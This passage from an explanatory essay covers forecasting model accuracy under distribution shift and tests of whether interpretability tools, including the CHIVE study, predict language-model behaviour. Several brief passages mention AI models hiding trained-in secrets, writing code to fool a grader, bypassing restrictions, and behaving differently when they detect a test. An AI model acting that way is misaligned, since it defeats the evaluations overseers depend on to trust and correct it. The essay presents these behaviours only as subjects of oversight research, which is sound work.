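The line is straightest after a *probit* transformation, Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. The relation is then

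Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

One of the shifts was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a second collection of small photographs gathered in nearly the same way. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted this line with a = 0.768 and b = −0.287. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore have about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, and one with 90% should have about 76%.

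Miller and colleagues found that the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2 and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The main exception was pretraining. On pictures from wildlife cameras in new places, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

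When the line fits this well, inspection can add little to a forecast of overall accuracy. It could still show which images a network will get wrong, since two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

### Replacing labels with agreement

Fitting the line requires labelled data from the new environment, which an analyst making a forecast doesn't have. Baek and colleagues found a way round this for neural networks. They measure the *agreement* between two networks, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same prediction. When accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows nearly the same line. They call this *agreement-on-the-line* and use it as follows:

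1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on familiar inputs, and again on the new ones.
2. Apply the probit transformation and fit a line to the results.
3. Use the slope and intercept of that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, another close copy of CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. It converts an accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10 into 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. The two lines differ more for CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line gives 87.6% and the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 83.6%.

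A second version of the method also uses the new agreement of each pair directly. For two networks, it sets

average new accuracy = new agreement + a·(average familiar accuracy − familiar agreement),

with every term on the probit scale. Each pair gives one equation, so three networks give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. With more networks there are more equations than unknowns, and least squares finds the best compromise.

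The table shows this version's average error in percentage points, next to the error of Garg and colleagues' confidence-based estimator. The second column shows how much of the variation in agreement the line explained.

| New inputs | Fit of the agreement line | Error using agreement | Error using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 99.7% | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 99.6% | 3.93 | 4.35 |
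| ImageNetV2, a close copy of ImageNet | 99.3% | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images from later years | 99.5% | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 22.6% | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 42.4% | 4.95 | 12.12 |

An analyst can see the poor fits in the last two rows without any labels, and so would know to distrust those estimates. Few of the internal markers offer a similar way to tell when they are unreliable.

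The method needs several networks, but they can be copies of one network saved at different points in training. With such copies, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. It doesn't work for random forests and other older methods, whose agreement follows a different line from their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts it to large pretrained models. Baek and colleagues could not explain why agreement and accuracy follow the same line, and they don't claim that they always do.

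### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The task has only two answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. In such a case, a test score from the familiar hospitals is almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new one, so inspection has much more room to improve on it. Peng and colleagues' connection-based score had one of its largest advantages over output-based methods on these same slides.

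Teney, Lin and colleagues found that the relation can also reverse. On several real datasets, networks that were more accurate on familiar inputs did worse on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies wrong labels in the training data as one cause. In an experiment with coloured digits, the researchers made a spurious cue less reliable in the new environment. Accuracy on familiar and new inputs rose together when few labels were wrong, but with many wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar inputs went with lower accuracy on new ones. Even then, the two accuracies rose together if training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

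Spurious cues can make the agreement method unreliable too. In experiments in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without a spurious cue but was higher than accuracy with one. This would happen if the networks relied on the same cue. For example, two networks that label every blond man "not blond" agree on all of those men even though both labels are wrong.

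The choice of test data may have made the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data look more dependable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which a shift in the data reveals that a model relies on a spurious cue. When those conditions hold, the linear relationship disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks still show it, which suggests that they don't change the cues in a way that would hurt a model relying on them.

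Even a good line can hide failures in part of the data. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the patients at a new hospital have a condition that was rare at the old one:

| | Old hospital | New hospital, other patients | New hospital, patients with the condition | New hospital, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 70% | 73.5% |

Model A is better at both hospitals overall, as the line predicts, but much worse for patients with the condition. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method of searching for such groups. In standard test collections, the search found groups in the new data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half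 of the new data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. Because OODSelect looks for reversals, it shows that they exist but not how likely they are in a group chosen for some other reason. It also needs labels from the new environment.

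*ODP-Bench* tested ten methods of forecasting accuracy without labels on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models, and checked whether each method ranked the models correctly. Agreement had a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.7 on 20 of the datasets, reaching 0.996 on ImageNetV2. But the correlation fell to −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, so choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy on either dataset would have been worse than choosing at random.

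All ten methods had trouble with three datasets built around spurious cues, including CheXpert. On each, at most one method had a correlation above 0.7. The researchers tested the models only on the group for which the cue is most misleading, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women. The models were often wrong about this group with high confidence, which misleads any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy. When the researchers instead split another dataset by type of object, without a strong spurious cue, the methods worked normally, so small groups are not in themselves the problem.

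### Whether people notice more errors in a transparent model

A person inspecting a model should be able to spot spurious cues and unusual inputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a clear view of a model helps. Across their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see its weights. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in people's answers came from the presentation.

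People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the large errors it made on apartments with unusual combinations of features. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. Seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model more closely when it was right.

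Transparency therefore helped participants predict the model's output but made them worse at noticing its mistakes, and both abilities matter in a new environment. This may depend on how the researchers displayed the weights, and the participants were not specialists looking for faults.

Specialists can also misread these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used two popular tools to look for common problems in data and models. One tool plots the separate curves of an additive model, like those Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and the other calculates SHAP values. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Similarly, people in the planted-cue experiments seldom rejected a faulty model unless someone had told them what to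 look for.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Software doesn't tire of reading weights, so an automated inspector might do better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on language models. They judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps to predict what the model will do when the input changes. Their system, CHIVE, makes such changes and measures the results:

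1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the model gives 30 new answers, and software counts how many show the behaviour.
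4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a whole number from 0 to `max` − 1, then adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the mistake.

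Each edit gives a claim to test, which is that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and discarded the rest. The false claims are plausible because the agent had chosen to try each of those edits. They then removed claims that named a vague cause, claims based on edits that changed several things at once, and claims whose results did not recur when an agent repeated the experiment, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

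The forecaster was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as what they represent.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
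- A *sparse autoencoder* lists the features that are most active at a given point in the text, with a short description of each.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because, in earlier tests, the tools had helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. The table shows how well each of three forecasters ranked true claims above false ones, measured by AUC.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
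|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the forecasts, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and when they allowed more requests or returned more activations per request. Using a language model to refine each tool's instructions overnight didn't help either.

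### Why the activation readings didn't help

The readings did change the forecasts. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising the code. Claude had to predict whether Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code, which showed that the expression came from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. From the conversation alone, Claude judged that the surrounding code was probably responsible. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly referred to preventing optimisation and never to decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. After reading them, Claude correctly predicted that the explanation would stay the same.

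In another case the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the description of another tool, where it was a default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Claude concluded that Gemma had come up with xqc as an example. Claude therefore predicted, wrongly, that changing the default would make no difference.

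The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such a statement for 479 true claims and found one for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to a forecast based on the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly contained little that a careful reader didn't already know.

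The natural-language autoencoder also made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so its overall accuracy changed little.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools did well in the earlier tests because the auditor only had to look for something out of place. A model trained to keep a secret word, for example, has that word in its activations even when the word appears nowhere in the conversation. In ordinary use, the cause of a model's behavior is usually part of the conversation, so nothing in the activations stands out.

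The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict how edits would change their own answers. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a source they had not trained on, and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The models had learned general patterns of behaviour from the examples and showed no sign of using private knowledge of their internals. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the later use of CHIVE to make training data from a newer Qwen model's behaviour.

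### How far the result extends

CHIVE starts from a behaviour that someone has already seen and makes one edit to the prompt in one conversation. A new environment may bring different users, much longer conversations or several changes at once. The researchers excluded edits that changed several things, so the test provides little evidence about novel combinations. They also excluded behaviour that shifted unpredictably with small changes in wording, and such behaviour could matter a great deal in practice.

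The forecaster could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid interventions because changing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations could nearly reveal it. The result is therefore compatible with the success of Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, which relies on interventions. Better tools might also be able to extract the missing causal information from the activations, or finding it might require studying the network's weights and circuits.

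Karvonen and colleagues give two more reasons why the test may understate how useful the tools are. First, most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Developers also use the tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer internal representation. Second, developers often want to know what a model was representing, such as whether it recognised that it was hiding something, rather than what it would do if the prompt changed.

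But such findings often depend on an unstated prediction. If a tool suggests that a model classed bypassing a restriction as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have followed the restriction had it classed bypassing it as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and checking them with interventions where possible. They also recommend reporting what the tool revealed separately from what anyone could have learned by reading the conversation.

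Research on interpretation often doesn't test whether inspection predicts more than outputs and test scores do. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many studies don't compare their methods rigorously with alternatives. They cite a benchmark for steering language models in which writing a better prompt or training the model further often outperformed methods based on the model's internals.

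### Running the model instead

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the best way to predict what a very capable AI system will do is usually to run it. The argument relies on *computational irreducibility*, the idea that for some systems no calculation gives the result faster than letting the system run. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without following every step of its orbit, but ecologists usually can't do the same for a forest, because too many living things affect one another. According to the essay, large neural networks acting in the world will probably be more like forests, so the most efficient way to predict their behavior is to run them in the exact environment where people will use them.

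The comparison with biology makes this claim plausible but doesn't prove it, and the claim clearly doesn't apply to every model. Anyone who knows the form of a straight-line model or a random forest can work out, without running it, how its predictions continue beyond the data. The essay also allows for broad predictions about complex systems. For example, a simple law relates the pressure and temperature of a gas, even though nobody can follow each molecule.

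A commenter on the essay replied that studying a network's internals might supply predictions of this broad kind. We can't predict the chess program AlphaZero's exact moves without running it, but someone who understood that it searches for moves leading to winning positions could predict that it will play well. Similarly, finding that an AI system checks whether it is being tested, and behaves differently when it isn't, would be important even if nobody could predict its exact actions. The commenter called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but thought the argument from irreducibility didn't rule it out.

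There are also environments where nobody can run the model in advance. For language models, the difficulty is often making a test realistic. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a member of the CHIVE team gives the example of testing whether a model would kill someone if it had the chance, which is hard to do without the model detecting the test. The team member expects inspection to be most useful in cases like this, where behaviour alone can't settle the question, and regards CHIVE's result as evidence against the tools but not a test of the strongest case for them.

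But nobody can check the tool in these cases. The main reason to trust it there would be its success on questions with known answers, and the three tools added nothing on CHIVE's questions.

Unreliable inspection can still be useful if it suggests which tests to run, but simply asking a language model for possible causes can do this too. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models, trained before the cases were published, and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten in every case.

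In those four cases, someone had already seen the behaviour and wanted to know the cause. Before a model moves to a new environment, the harder task is often to think of a mistake that nobody has seen. Neuhaus and colleagues' search identified one such mistake, involving hummingbird feeders. A good score on ordinary test images gave no reason to test the model on photographs of feeders without birds.
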